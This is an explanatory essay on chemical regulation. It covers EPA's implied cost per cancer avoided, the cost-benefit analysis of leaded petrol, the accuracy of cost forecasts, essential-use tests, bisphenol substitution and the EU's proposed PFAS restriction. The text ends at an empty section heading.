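"Everything else" covers politics and other influences they could not measure. They then looked for the values of a and b that best predicted what EPA had done. The ratio a ÷ b is the cost per cancer prevented at which a ban only just seems worthwhile, so it is the most EPA was in effect willing to have the country spend to prevent one cancer. With costs in millions of dollars, a was 4.85 and b was 0.099, which implies a limit of about $49 million per cancer in 1989 dollars, or more than $100 million today.

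EPA had complete figures for 31 of the asbestos products and banned 21 of them. It banned replacement linings for drum brakes, expecting this to prevent 136 cancers at about $100,000 each. It spared the diaphragms in chlorine plants, where a ban would have cost $2.3 billion and prevented 0.2 cancers. (EPA did not discount these cancers, so the figures differ from those the Fifth Circuit used.) Its decisions were less consistent between these extremes. EPA banned asbestos shingles at $77 million per cancer but spared asbestos packing at $43 million. The formula predicts 87% of the decisions correctly, compared with 68% for guessing "ban" every time.

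| Decisions | Implied price per cancer avoided (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Asbestos products, everyone exposed | $49 million |
| Asbestos products, workers only | $71 million |
| Asbestos products, other people | $34 million |
| Pesticides, people who spray them | $52 million |
| Pesticides, people who eat the food | Under $100,000 |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | $15 million |
| *For comparison: wage studies* | *About $5 million* |

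People may reasonably want more protection from asbestos than from a risk they accept for higher pay, but Van Houtven and Cropper found it hard to believe that the difference was worth another $44 million per life saved. The true cost per life saved was probably even higher, because EPA ignored the delay before the cancers appear and the dangers of substitutes. If every cancer appeared ten years after exposure, the cost would be $65 million at a 3% discount rate. Many experts also thought EPA's risk estimates were near the highest plausible figures.

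The difference in how regulators weighed risks to workers and consumers is uncertain for asbestos, because the same products endangered both groups and the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error. The difference is much larger for pesticides. More cancers among people who spray them made a ban significantly more likely, while more cancers among people who eat the food had almost no effect.

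This suggests that officials gave little weight to diffuse harm, but they may instead have distrusted the risk estimates. EPA estimated that benomyl, a fungicide, caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts and another 200 through almonds. Those estimates assumed that every nut carried the maximum legal residue, although most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts. Officials who knew this had good reason to discount the estimates. The study cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

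Other features of the pesticide decisions fit the idea of balancing. Banning a use would have cost growers an average of $15.7 million in the first year for the uses EPA allowed to continue, and $2.9 million for those it cancelled. EPA was much more likely to ban a pesticide when there was evidence that it harmed reproduction, for example by causing miscarriages. The researchers also tested whether EPA banned pesticides regardless of cost once the risk to any one group passed some limit. For people who spray pesticides, the limit that best fitted the data was a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100. Adding such limits improved the predictions, but the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (a test score of 7.80 against a required 7.82).

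### Balancing where the law forbade it

The Clean Air Act told EPA to set limits on the air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety" and without considering cost, but EPA considered cost anyway. Its choices before 1987 imply a value of about $15 million per cancer avoided, less than a third of the value under the two laws that required balancing costs and benefits.

In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in a vinyl chloride case that EPA must reduce risk to an acceptable level before considering cost. After that, cost no longer had a detectable effect on EPA's decisions when the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. In 1990, for example, EPA chose controls on benzene waste that cost $98 million a year and prevented about half a cancer a year, or nearly $180 million per cancer prevented. Below that level of risk, EPA's decisions still implied a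 value of $15 million per cancer prevented, as they had before the ruling. For example, EPA declined to control radioactive emissions from coal-fired power stations, which would have cost $4.4 billion a year to prevent one cancer every five years.

Requiring agencies to balance costs and benefits therefore did not make regulation cheap, and officials under a risk-only rule still weighed costs until a court enforced the rule. Congress can require an agency to compare costs with benefits without settling what value to put on a life.

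These results show what EPA did, but not why. Officials might never have compared costs with cancers, and might simply have responded to growers, who presumably complain most about expensive bans. Van Houtven and Cropper partly addressed this by adding the public comments of growers and environmental groups to the pesticide model. The comments improved its predictions but did not change the estimated price per cancer case avoided among people who spray. Missing data are a more serious problem, since EPA had no cost figure for 78 of the 245 pesticide uses. The sample also leaves out every chemical that EPA never reviewed, and the courts later overturned many of the asbestos bans.

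### The best case for counting

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis usually cite leaded petrol as its greatest success. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s because it was the cheapest way to raise octane, which prevents engine knocking. EPA had limited lead since 1973 because it is poisonous, especially to young children, and ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. In 1984 William Ruckelshaus, who had banned DDT in 1972 and had returned to run EPA, proposed much lower limits. The final rule cut the limit from 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.50 grams in July 1985 and 0.10 grams in January 1986.

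*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) set out EPA's reasoning. The agency estimated the cost by running a computer model of American refineries under the old and new lead limits and taking the difference. To estimate the benefits, it first had to show that lead from petrol got into people. A national health survey in the late 1970s had measured lead in the blood of a large sample of Americans. The average rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell over the years as refiners used less lead. Petrol accounted for about half the lead in their blood.

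| Effects in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less pollution other than lead | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Cost of refining** | **608** |
| **Net benefit** | **7,213** |

The largest benefit, from lower blood pressure, was also the least certain. Two new studies had linked lead to blood pressure, and EPA's analysts used them to predict 5,160 fewer deaths in 1986, which they valued at $1 million each. EPA did not rely on these studies for the rule, but asked for comments on them while it considered a total ban. Without the blood-pressure effects, the benefits were still about three times the cost.

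The EPA's rule cutting lead in petrol would pay for itself even if lead were harmless to people. Lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, and the analysts calculated that someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would save about $17. Nationally, they found that drivers' savings would exceed refiners' extra costs. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers put it in cars designed for unleaded. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) describes this fuel switching, along with tampering with engines, as a major reason for the rule.

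The value EPA placed on children's health was conservative. The rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1986, the level at which doctors then recommended follow-up. EPA valued this at $3,500 per child, about $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching. The analysts put no value on preventing lasting damage to a child's mind, or on benefits to children who started below 25 micrograms, though they expected the rule to keep 1.7 million children below 15.

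### Would an earlier analysis have blocked the rule?

Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey (2005), in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, reject the usual lesson of this story. They point out that by 1985 the fight over lead was more than ten years old. EPA had issued its first limits without a favourable cost-benefit analysis, and the industry had fought them in court and lost. In their view, an analyst in the early 1970s could easily have counted the costs but not most of the benefits, so cost-benefit analysis would have hindered a decision that almost everyone now approves of.

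The health evidence largely supports the view that an earlier cost-benefit analysis would have failed to justify limits on lead in petrol. The national survey that linked lead in petrol to lead in blood did not begin until 1976. The link was clear partly because EPA's limits and new cars that needed unleaded petrol were already reducing lead use. The early rules therefore helped to produce the data that later justified a stricter one. But engineers could have measured at least some of the savings on exhausts and spark plugs without blood tests, so an earlier analysis might have succeeded. The 1985 analysis was also timely, since the government had considered loosening the lead limits only three years before.

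Their second case is the federal Bureau of Reclamation's plan in the 1960s to build two hydroelectric dams in the Grand Canyon, which Congress refused in 1968 after a public campaign. Economists who opposed the dams had argued that nuclear power would be cheaper. Ackerman and his co-authors reply that it turned out to be much more expensive than those economists assumed, so a correct calculation would have favoured the dams.

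That calculation, however, compared one source of electricity with another and put no value on the canyon. Because it left out the main harm, it was a poor cost-benefit analysis even by the method's own standards. Economists were just starting to deal with this problem. In 1967 John Krutilla of Resources for the Future argued that people value wild places they will never visit. A few years later he and his colleagues included the value of an undammed river in an analysis of Hells Canyon, on the border of Idaho and Oregon, and concluded that the dam there was not worth building. The Grand Canyon case shows that an analyst can easily leave out whatever has no price, but it is weaker evidence that the method must always do so.

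Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, is the strongest example for critics of cost-benefit analysis. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a very rare liver cancer. Within the year OSHA cut the legal limit on workplace exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. The companies said they could not meet the new limit, and few deaths were known. Ackerman and his co-authors argue that a cost-benefit test would probably have rejected such a strict rule.

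A rough check is possible using a closely related EPA rule from the mid-1970s, which limited the vinyl chloride that the same kinds of plant released into the outside air. EPA expected the rule to cut cancers from 11 a year to about 0.5, at a cost of $149 million a year in 1989 dollars. That is about $14 million per cancer prevented, nearly three times what the wage studies would justify. But OSHA's rule cost only 20% to 25% of what was forecast. If EPA overestimated its costs by the same proportion, its rule cost around $3 million to $3.6 million per cancer prevented, which the wage studies would justify. They would not justify that cost if the cancers come 30 years after exposure and the analyst discounts them at 3%.

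An analyst in 1974 would have had only the high cost forecast, and would usually have valued a death at the victim's lost earnings. The rule would almost certainly have failed a cost-benefit test. This counts against using the cost-benefit analysis of the 1970s as a veto. The case against today's methods is weaker because they value lives much more highly, but they still depend on cost forecasts that may be several times too high.

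### What defenders say in reply

The economist Robert Hahn and Cass Sunstein, who have jointly proposed extending cost-benefit analysis to more of the government, treat it as an imperfect check on other ways of deciding, which also go wrong. Sunstein argues that people overreact to dangers that make the news and neglect those that do not, and that cost-benefit analysis corrects both mistakes. The critics also chose their three cases because the decisions turned out well. A fair test would also include rules that a proper analysis would have prevented, and nobody has drawn up an unbiased list of both kinds of case.

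Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often point out that the cost of saving a life varies widely between rules. John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compiled the best-known list in the 1980s, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*. Among final rules, the cost per life ran from $100,000 for safer steering columns in cars to $132 million for a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed. If those numbers are right, moving money from the expensive rules to the cheap ones would save many more people.

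The list's most notorious entry, $72 billion per life saved for a limit on formaldehyde at work, was only a proposal. The 11 most expensive of the 44 entries were all either proposals or options that the agency had rejected, so they don't show what regulation cost. Heinzerling objected in 1998 that Morrall had also discounted future deaths at 10% a year. At that rate a death 30 years away counts as 0.06 of a death today, so a rule that prevents such deaths from cancer looks 17 times as expensive per life as an equally costly rule that prevents the same number of car deaths now.

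There is better evidence that analysis can strengthen rules. EPA reviewed 15 of its own impact analyses and found that they had led to stricter rules as often as to looser ones. The 15 analyses cost about $10 million in total, and three of them identified improvements worth more than $10 billion. However, EPA was assessing its own work, and $6.7 billion of the gain came from leaded petrol. The leaded petrol result shows that analysis can do more than block rules, but not that the typical analysis was worth much.

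### How far off were the cost forecasts?

The vinyl chloride case raises the question of whether regulators usually overestimate costs. For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson consulted more than 50 experts but found only 25 rules with both a detailed agency forecast and a later estimate of what happened. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure came within 25% of it. The version they published in 2000 covered 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated the cost of 3.

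New technology explains some of the overestimates. Within a year of OSHA's vinyl chloride rule, manufacturers had a process that stripped the leftover gas out of the plastic and also improved production. In 1986 no company could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in place of a CFC. Sometimes people adapted. When the government planned to limit a chemical residue in cattle in the 1970s, officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the actual number was three.

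Other rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than planned. OSHA's limit on fumes from coke ovens was cheap mainly because many companies did not comply. EPA expected a ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year, but then let them use paraquat, which is also poisonous but was more cost-effective. Farmers saved about $400,000 a year, but the environment benefited less than EPA had planned. In the 1999 sample, the agencies overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for 9 of the 25 rules and underestimated it for 4.

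The cost per unit of pollution removed is therefore a fairer measure of the forecasts' accuracy. By that measure, the EPA's estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. Its 1988 forecast for CFCs was among the accurate ones, although the lower of its two estimates was too low, partly because governments later brought the phase-out forward.

The way agencies write rules also tends to push their cost forecasts up. If an estimate is too low, the industry complains and the agency corrects it, but few people have a reason to complain about one that is too high. Agencies sometimes choose a high figure on purpose because they expect a lawsuit, and they have good reason to if a court will review the rule as closely as the Fifth Circuit reviewed the asbestos ban. They also often relax a rule shortly before publishing it, without recalculating its cost. Harrington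 and colleagues contrast this with weapons and city railways, where officials and contractors both want a bigger project and the cost usually turns out higher than forecast.

The sample of 25 rules probably exaggerates how often agencies overestimate costs, because eight of the rules used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which are far rarer among regulations in general. The agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. In the best-known case, industry warned that cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations would cost up to $1,500 a ton, but companies later traded permits at about $150. Part of the saving came from cheaper rail transport, which brought low-sulphur coal east and was unrelated to the rule. The eighth rule covered leaded petrol. Refiners phased out lead faster than EPA expected, so the rule may have cost less than forecast, but oil prices collapsed soon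 afterwards and made it impossible to tell.

The comparisons also count only what companies spend to comply, and leave out managers' time and the investments that companies forgo. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than companies' direct spending, but nobody can reliably assign the extra costs to one rule. Critics who think regulation costs more than agencies admit may be right about the total cost, even if environmentalists are right that companies spend less on compliance than agencies estimate.

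### Are the forecasts biased or just poor?

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys of past forecasts, most of which found more overestimates than underestimates. An unbiased forecaster could produce the same pattern. Suppose nine rules turn out to cost $80 million each and a tenth costs $280 million. The average is $100 million, so someone who forecasts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson therefore thinks the many advocates who have concluded that regulators should lower their cost estimates go too far.

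Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is misleading too. If a forecast is $100 million and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is unbiased. But the ratio is 2 in one case and 0.67 in the other, which averages 1.33, making it look as though the forecaster overestimates costs by a third.

Simpson, an economist at EPA, instead tested whether forecasts differed systematically from the later estimates, and could not show that they did. He found only 18 usable comparisons, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. His stronger conclusion is that individual forecasts are often far off, whatever their average error. He summarises a 2005 White House budget office survey of 40 rules, in which 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. Dutch forecasts were unusually accurate. Their total for eight environmental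 rules was only 13% too high, which one group of researchers credits to the country's good statistics.

More recent rules have been no easier to forecast. In 2011 EPA expected its limits on mercury from power stations to cost $9.6 billion a year. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) reports one later expert estimate of about an eighth of that, and says the exact figure will probably never be known. Natural gas became cheap and replaced a good deal of coal power, and many of the remaining coal plants found cheaper ways to comply. A changed baseline that lowers a rule's costs usually lowers its benefits too. Another version of the same article, the Center for Progressive Reform's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, points out that some of the benefits expected from the mercury rule might have happened without it.

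### Were the benefits overstated too?

A rule that cost less than forecast was not necessarily a better bargain, because its benefits may also have been smaller than forecast. Where companies failed to comply, or polluted less to begin with than the agency had assumed, the agency overstated both. Where a new process made the same reduction cheaper, as with vinyl chloride, the agency overstated only the cost, so the rule was a better bargain than forecast.

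EPA greatly understated the benefit of cutting lead in petrol. Scott Grosse and colleagues, including Schwartz, estimated in 2002 that the fall in lead exposure since the late 1970s would be worth between $110 billion and $319 billion for each year's group of two-year-olds, mainly through higher intelligence and earnings. Their estimate also covers the removal of lead from food cans and paint, and a much larger fall in exposure than the 1985 rule alone produced. Even so, it is hundreds of times the $600 million that EPA counted for children in 1986.

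Such checks on benefits are rare. According to the 1999 study, agencies have neither a legal duty nor much incentive to review their own rules, and the results might embarrass them. Harrington and Morgenstern add in *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* that researchers have no settled standard for judging whether an impact analysis succeeded. Methods have improved since, but Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang (2024) find in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation* that most of the progress has been in measuring what companies spend to comply, while the benefits to society remain much harder to measure. A company can look up what it paid for a filter, but researchers have to estimate how many cancers a rule prevented by comparing against a baseline, just as the agency did before the rule.

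## When should some uses of a harmful product be allowed to continue?

Most products have many uses, and the law can treat each one separately, so a regulator who distrusts a forecast does not have to make a single all-or-nothing decision based on it. Most "bans" end some uses soon, some later and some not at all. The American order against DDT, for example, still allowed its use for disease control. For each use, a regulator has roughly five choices.

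| Measure | How it works | Example | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Sale and use stop at once | DCPA, a weedkiller that can harm unborn children, which EPA halted in 2024 | Severe harm that even a short delay would add to |
| Phase-out | Everyone stops by a set date, often in steps | CFCs in refrigerators | A substitute exists, but factories need time |
| Time-limited exemption | Named uses continue for a fixed period | CFC asthma inhalers | No acceptable substitute yet |
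| Controlled use | Use continues under limits on exposure or leaks | Asbestos diaphragms in European chlorine plants until 2025 | A few sites that inspectors can check |
| Tax | Anyone may buy, at a higher price | Norway's tax on the solvent trichloroethylene | Many users whose needs the regulator doesn't know |

Sweden, Germany and Norway took different approaches to trichloroethylene, a solvent that removes grease from metal and can cause cancer. Sweden banned professional use from 1996. Many companies applied for exemptions, and a dispute over one application reached the European Court of Justice, which accepted the ban in 2000. Germany let companies keep using the solvent in enclosed equipment that captures the vapour, and Norway taxed it heavily from 2000. The economists Daniel Slunge and Thomas Sterner compared the three policies in 2001 and judged that Germany's equipment rules and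 Norway's tax had worked at least as well as Sweden's ban.

Norway's early figures make the tax look more effective than it was, because companies stocked up before it began. But the result makes sense, since under a tax the companies that can switch cheaply do so first, and officials don't have to find out which ones they are. The drawback is that a company willing to pay can go on exposing its workers.

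### Needed, and impossible to replace

In 2019 Ian Cousins, an environmental chemist at Stockholm University, and his colleagues proposed another way of sorting uses. They borrowed it from the Montreal Protocol, whose members had agreed in 1992 on when a country could go on making CFCs after the phase-out. To count as essential, a use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. It also had to have no feasible substitute that was acceptable for health and the environment.

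Cousins and his colleagues applied this test to PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that repel water and grease. They classed dental floss, ski wax and water-repellent surf shorts as non-essential uses, which regulators could ban even if nothing else worked as well. Substitutable uses, such as most firefighting foams, matter but have alternatives. Essential uses included certain medical devices and protective clothing for workers. A use would stay essential only until someone found an alternative, so companies would have a reason to keep looking.

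In April 2024 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its own criteria for when the most harmful chemicals may still be used. It kept both Montreal conditions and listed what could count as necessary or critical, including treating illness, supplying energy, research and protecting cultural heritage. A substitute does not have to perform as well as the original, as long as society can accept the difference. The criteria have no legal force until legislators write them into a particular law. Minnesota has already passed a law that, from 2032, bans products with intentionally added PFAS unless the state finds the use "currently unavoidable", which it defines in much the same terms as the Commission.

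Cost-benefit analysis measures what a use is worth, whereas the essential-use test considers only whether people need it and whether something else would do. In the invented solvent example, banning the solvent in factories that clean precision instruments would cost $60 million a year and save one life, so cost-benefit analysis favoured ventilation instead. Under the essential-use test, factories that clean surgical instruments would keep the solvent and factories that clean luxury watches would lose it, even if the cost and the deaths were identical. The test can also be too lenient. If the solvent killed 50 people a year in the surgical factories, a ban would be worth $600 million a year at $12 million a life, ten times its cost, yet the use would still count as essential.

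### Who decides what is a luxury?

The most common objection is that officials shouldn't rank other people's purposes. Someone who pays extra for a stain-proof carpet has shown that stain-proofing matters to them, and an official who calls it a luxury is replacing the buyer's taste with the official's own. Supporters reply that the test applies to what the chemical does in a product, so nobody has to decide whether people need carpets or mascara, only whether these products need PFAS. But somebody still has to decide how much stain-proofing matters. Supporters have a better reply, which is that the buyer's payment reflects only the benefit to the buyer and not the harm to people who drink the polluted water.

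The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can decide which uses of a harmful product to allow. Each government nominated the uses it considered essential, a technical panel checked for substitutes, and the members decided together. They allowed asthma inhalers and a solvent for the Space Shuttle's rocket motors, and rejected many other requests. Their decisions were easier than those a regulator of PFAS would face, because by then most users of CFCs had substitutes.

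A more serious objection is that the test ignores how much harm each use does. A frivolous use may be sealed inside a device and leak almost nothing, while an essential one releases tonnes. Supporters recommend the test mainly for chemicals that last so long, or are so poorly understood, that nobody can estimate the harm well enough to price it. For those chemicals it is a sensible first filter, and it saves regulators from analysing every use in detail, as EPA spent years doing for asbestos. But where good estimates of harm exist, there is little reason to ignore them.

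### When the replacement is as bad

Both methods go wrong if the regulator misjudges the substitute. Replacing a harmful product with one that turns out to be as bad or worse is called regrettable substitution, and the standard example is bisphenol A (BPA). Manufacturers used BPA to make hard clear plastic, line food cans and develop the print on till receipts, but it mimics the hormone oestrogen. After parents became alarmed, the EU banned it in baby bottles in 2011. The United States did the same in 2012, after American manufacturers had already stopped using it in them.

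Many makers of "BPA-free" goods switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, whose molecules closely resemble BPA's. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory studies of the two replacements and concluded that they act on hormones about as strongly as BPA. The EU restricted BPA in receipts from 2020, and many paper makers also switched to bisphenol S.

How regrettable this was depends on how dangerous BPA is, and experts disagree about that. The European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. Germany's risk-assessment institute rejected that figure and set a limit 1,000 times higher, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers the amounts in food safe. If BPA does little harm at everyday doses, the replacements may not do much either, and the switch mostly wasted money. If it is harmful, millions of people who thought they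 had avoided the danger were still exposed to it.

A regulator therefore has to compare the risks of a product with those of its substitutes. The judges in the 1991 asbestos case required this only once a company produced credible evidence of a substitute's risks. Under the 2016 version of TSCA, EPA must consider, as far as practicable, whether a safer and feasible alternative will be available when a ban takes effect. Both duties are hard to meet because researchers have usually studied the old chemical for decades and the new one hardly at all. Bisphenol S, for example, looked safer than bisphenol A partly because few people had tested it.

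Regulators can restrict chemicals in groups to stop manufacturers from replacing a banned chemical with a close substitute. When the EU banned BPA in food packaging in December 2024, it also banned other bisphenols that it classes as hazardous. But the wider the group, the more likely it is to include chemicals that do little harm.

### Forever chemicals

Europe is now trying the group approach on a much larger scale. In a substitution much like the bisphenol one, PFAS makers had already replaced PFOA, long used to make non-stick coatings, with a related chemical called GenX. The EU listed GenX as a substance of very high concern in 2019. In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting the whole PFAS family of more than 10,000 substances under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

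People call PFAS "forever chemicals" because their carbon-fluorine bonds hardly break down, so every release adds to what is already in water and soil. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *What you need to know about the updated PFAS restriction dossier*, a summary by the five authorities that prepared the dossier, links combined exposure to a higher risk of liver, immune and reproductive effects. A 2019 study for the Nordic Council of Ministers estimated the health cost in Europe at €52 billion to €84 billion a year. The estimate extrapolates from findings about a few well-studied PFAS to whole populations, and part of the cost comes from pollution that no new restriction can undo.

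The authorities revised their proposal in 2025 after receiving more than 5,600 comments. It now covers 23 sectors, and they compared three options:

- a full ban 18 months after the law takes effect
- the same ban with exemptions, most of them lasting 6.5 or 13.5 years, for uses that lack a ready substitute
- continued use under strict limits on emissions

The proposal generally gives the longer exemption to uses of PFAS for which research has found no possible alternative, or for which certifying one would take more than 6.5 years. For the manufacture of PFAS itself, the preferred option is emission limits, so that exempt users still have a supply. A plant would eventually be allowed to release no more than 0.01% of its yearly output.

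Without a restriction, the authorities expect Europe to use about 27 million tonnes of PFAS over 30 years and to release 4.7 million tonnes. A full ban would cut releases by 96%, and a ban with exemptions by 83%. The table gives their estimates for some sectors.

| Sector | Releases over 30 years without a restriction (tonnes) | Cut under a full ban | Cut with exemptions | Option the authorities favour |
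|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerants and other fluorinated gases | 1,805,000 | 95% | 83% | Exemptions |
| Transport | 738,000 | 94% | 61% | None is satisfactory |
| Clothing, carpets and other textiles | 665,000 | 95% | 95% | Exemptions |
| Medical devices | 388,000 | 97% | 97% | Exemptions |
| Electronics and semiconductors | 94,000 | 98% | 79% | Exemptions or emission limits |
| Cosmetics | 1,165 | 94% | Not assessed | Full ban |
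| Ski wax | 14 | 90% | Not assessed | Full ban |

Cosmetics, ski wax and miscellaneous consumer goods, the products easiest to call luxuries, together account for less than 0.05% of expected releases. Textiles account for a much larger share, but the authorities expect narrow exemptions for them to lower the cost without noticeably weakening the restriction. Transport is the hardest case because the authorities consider a full ban too expensive, but exemptions would leave more than a third of the releases in place.

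Companies had supplied too little cost data for the authorities to put a total price on any option. The authorities instead ranked costs on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", using the lack of substitutes as one of the main signs of a high cost. They then compared that rank with the percentage cut in emissions and treated any cut below 70% as too small. They applied this threshold inconsistently, rejecting transport exemptions under which emissions would fall by 61% but accepting lubricant exemptions under which emissions would fall by 62%. Their method resembles half of the essential-use test, because they considered whether a use could be replaced but not whether anyone needed it.

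### Two committees, two answers

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has one committee for risk and another for costs and benefits, and they disagreed about exemptions. In its final opinion of March 2026, the risk committee supported a nearly complete ban on PFAS. According to *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, the committee accepted some general exceptions, such as medicines and spare parts, but the only exemptions for particular uses it supported were those for protective equipment. It calculated that the authorities' proposed exemptions would shrink the reduction in emissions from 96% to 76% and release about 700,000 more tonnes over 30 years.

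The socio-economic committee's draft opinion, also from March, supported a broad restriction with exemptions. Its chair, María Ottati, said in AIHA (2026), a workplace-health association's publication, that some uses should continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. But the committee objected to granting exemptions just because no substitute exists, and wanted the authorities to compare the costs with the emissions for each use. It also found the exemption periods somewhat arbitrary.

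The committee judged that exemptions for most medical devices were justified or likely to be. It rejected several for fluorinated gases as drafted because they would conflict with an existing EU law on those gases, and it lacked the data to reach a conclusion on food packaging. It was stricter than the risk committee about the active ingredients of medicines and pesticides, and refused to endorse an exemption without an end date because nobody had assessed what a ban would do. One request was for PVDF, a PFAS plastic, in instrument strings for professional musicians. The committee thought a 13.5-year exemption "could be justified" but said the decision depended on how much policymakers valued culture, a question the essential-use test was meant to settle.

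The committees disagree largely because they had different tasks, much as a risk-only rule and a balancing rule give different answers about the same solvent. Choosing between the committees' positions would require a value for the extra 700,000 tonnes, and nobody has a good one. In 2015, the economists Frans Oosterhuis and Roy Brouwer concluded from past decisions on persistent and toxic chemicals that regulators would rarely reject a measure costing less than €1,000 per kilogram. At that price, avoiding 700,000 tonnes would be worth €700 billion. But those decisions mostly concerned much smaller quantities of chemicals known to be poisonous, while the largest source of PFAS releases is gases that generally have low toxicity to people. Some of those gases, including HFC-134a, are replacements for CFCs.

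Neither committee examined the eight sectors that the authorities added in 2025, which include seals, machinery and military equipment. Agence Europe's *Eight sectors added to PFAS restriction proposal* (2025) reported that ECHA had warned they would get no specific assessment. In its draft, the socio-economic committee recommended exempting every use in these sectors until somebody evaluates them. This avoids banning parts that factories cannot run without, but it gives companies in those sectors little reason to replace PFAS quickly.

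*ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026), from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, calls for few exemptions in any sector, strict time limits on them, and caution where the evidence is still uncertain. Companies asked for the restriction to leave out all fluoropolymers, the plastics in the PFAS family, but the socio-economic committee did not accept this, according to White & Case. A fixed end date with a review seems better than either a short deadline or none. A fixed date keeps up the pressure to find a substitute, and governments can extend it if research fails. The five authorities suggested such a review for the 13.5-year exemptions, but left it to the Commission to provide one.

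According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), the socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, ending almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported the same day that the agency still favours an EU-wide restriction. The Commission will now draft the law and decide on it with the member states.

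A long list of exemptions also needs inspectors who can tell a legal use from an illegal one. The authorities estimate that monitoring would cost €10 million to €100 million a year. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (November 2026) found that a third of member states carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions already in force under chemicals law.

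## What should a regulator do before the harm is proven?

Five European authorities propose to restrict the whole PFAS family of chemicals, although they have strong evidence against only a few of them, because proving harm for each one could take decades. A regulator who acts on incomplete evidence may restrict something harmless (a false positive), while one who waits may permit something harmful (a false negative).

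Banning a safe product and allowing a harmful one are rarely equally bad mistakes. Suppose a product will bring benefits worth 30 and may do harm worth 100. The expected value of allowing it is 30 minus 100 times the probability of harm, so a ban is better if that probability exceeds 30%. If the harm would be 1,000, a ban is better above 3%. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify a ban without proof of harm, and the worse the possible harm, the less evidence it requires. But it requires an estimate of the probability, and for a new product nobody may have a good one.

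### Precaution and innovation

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not delay protection against a serious harm because it has not been fully proven. Governments adopted a mild version at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, which covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. Campaigners and scientists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a product.

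Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions can do harm too. Banning DDT pushed farmers towards a more poisonous insecticide, so a rule against taking any chance of harm would have forbidden both banning DDT and allowing it. The mild version avoids this problem because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but that also means it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how strict a regulator should be.

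In 2013 the heads of 12 large firms, including Bayer and BASF, answered by asking EU leaders to follow an "innovation principle" and consider the effect on innovation whenever they planned precautionary laws. A regulator can follow both this and the Rio version, but they are meant to correct different errors. Supporters of precaution worry about people who fall ill before the harm is proven, while supporters of innovation worry about people who would have gained from a product that never reached them, and who usually don't know what they missed.

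Supporters and opponents of precaution both have interests to defend. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames the opposition on companies that expect short-term costs and on scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept a cause. The agency itself campaigns for wider use of the precautionary principle.

### Easy to change or easy to judge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can change a new technology cheaply but cannot yet foresee its harm. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake, and looking hard for mistakes.

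Nuclear power is an example of this entrenchment. According to *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water ones and were probably safer. But the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, and private companies built on the Navy's work to develop power stations. Heavy water fell behind almost everywhere except Canada.

Some harmful technologies are much harder to give up than others. Rich countries stopped making CFCs within nine years of the Montreal Protocol. Petrol cars have lasted much longer, although researchers have known for decades that they pollute more than electric ones.

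### How long governments ignored warnings

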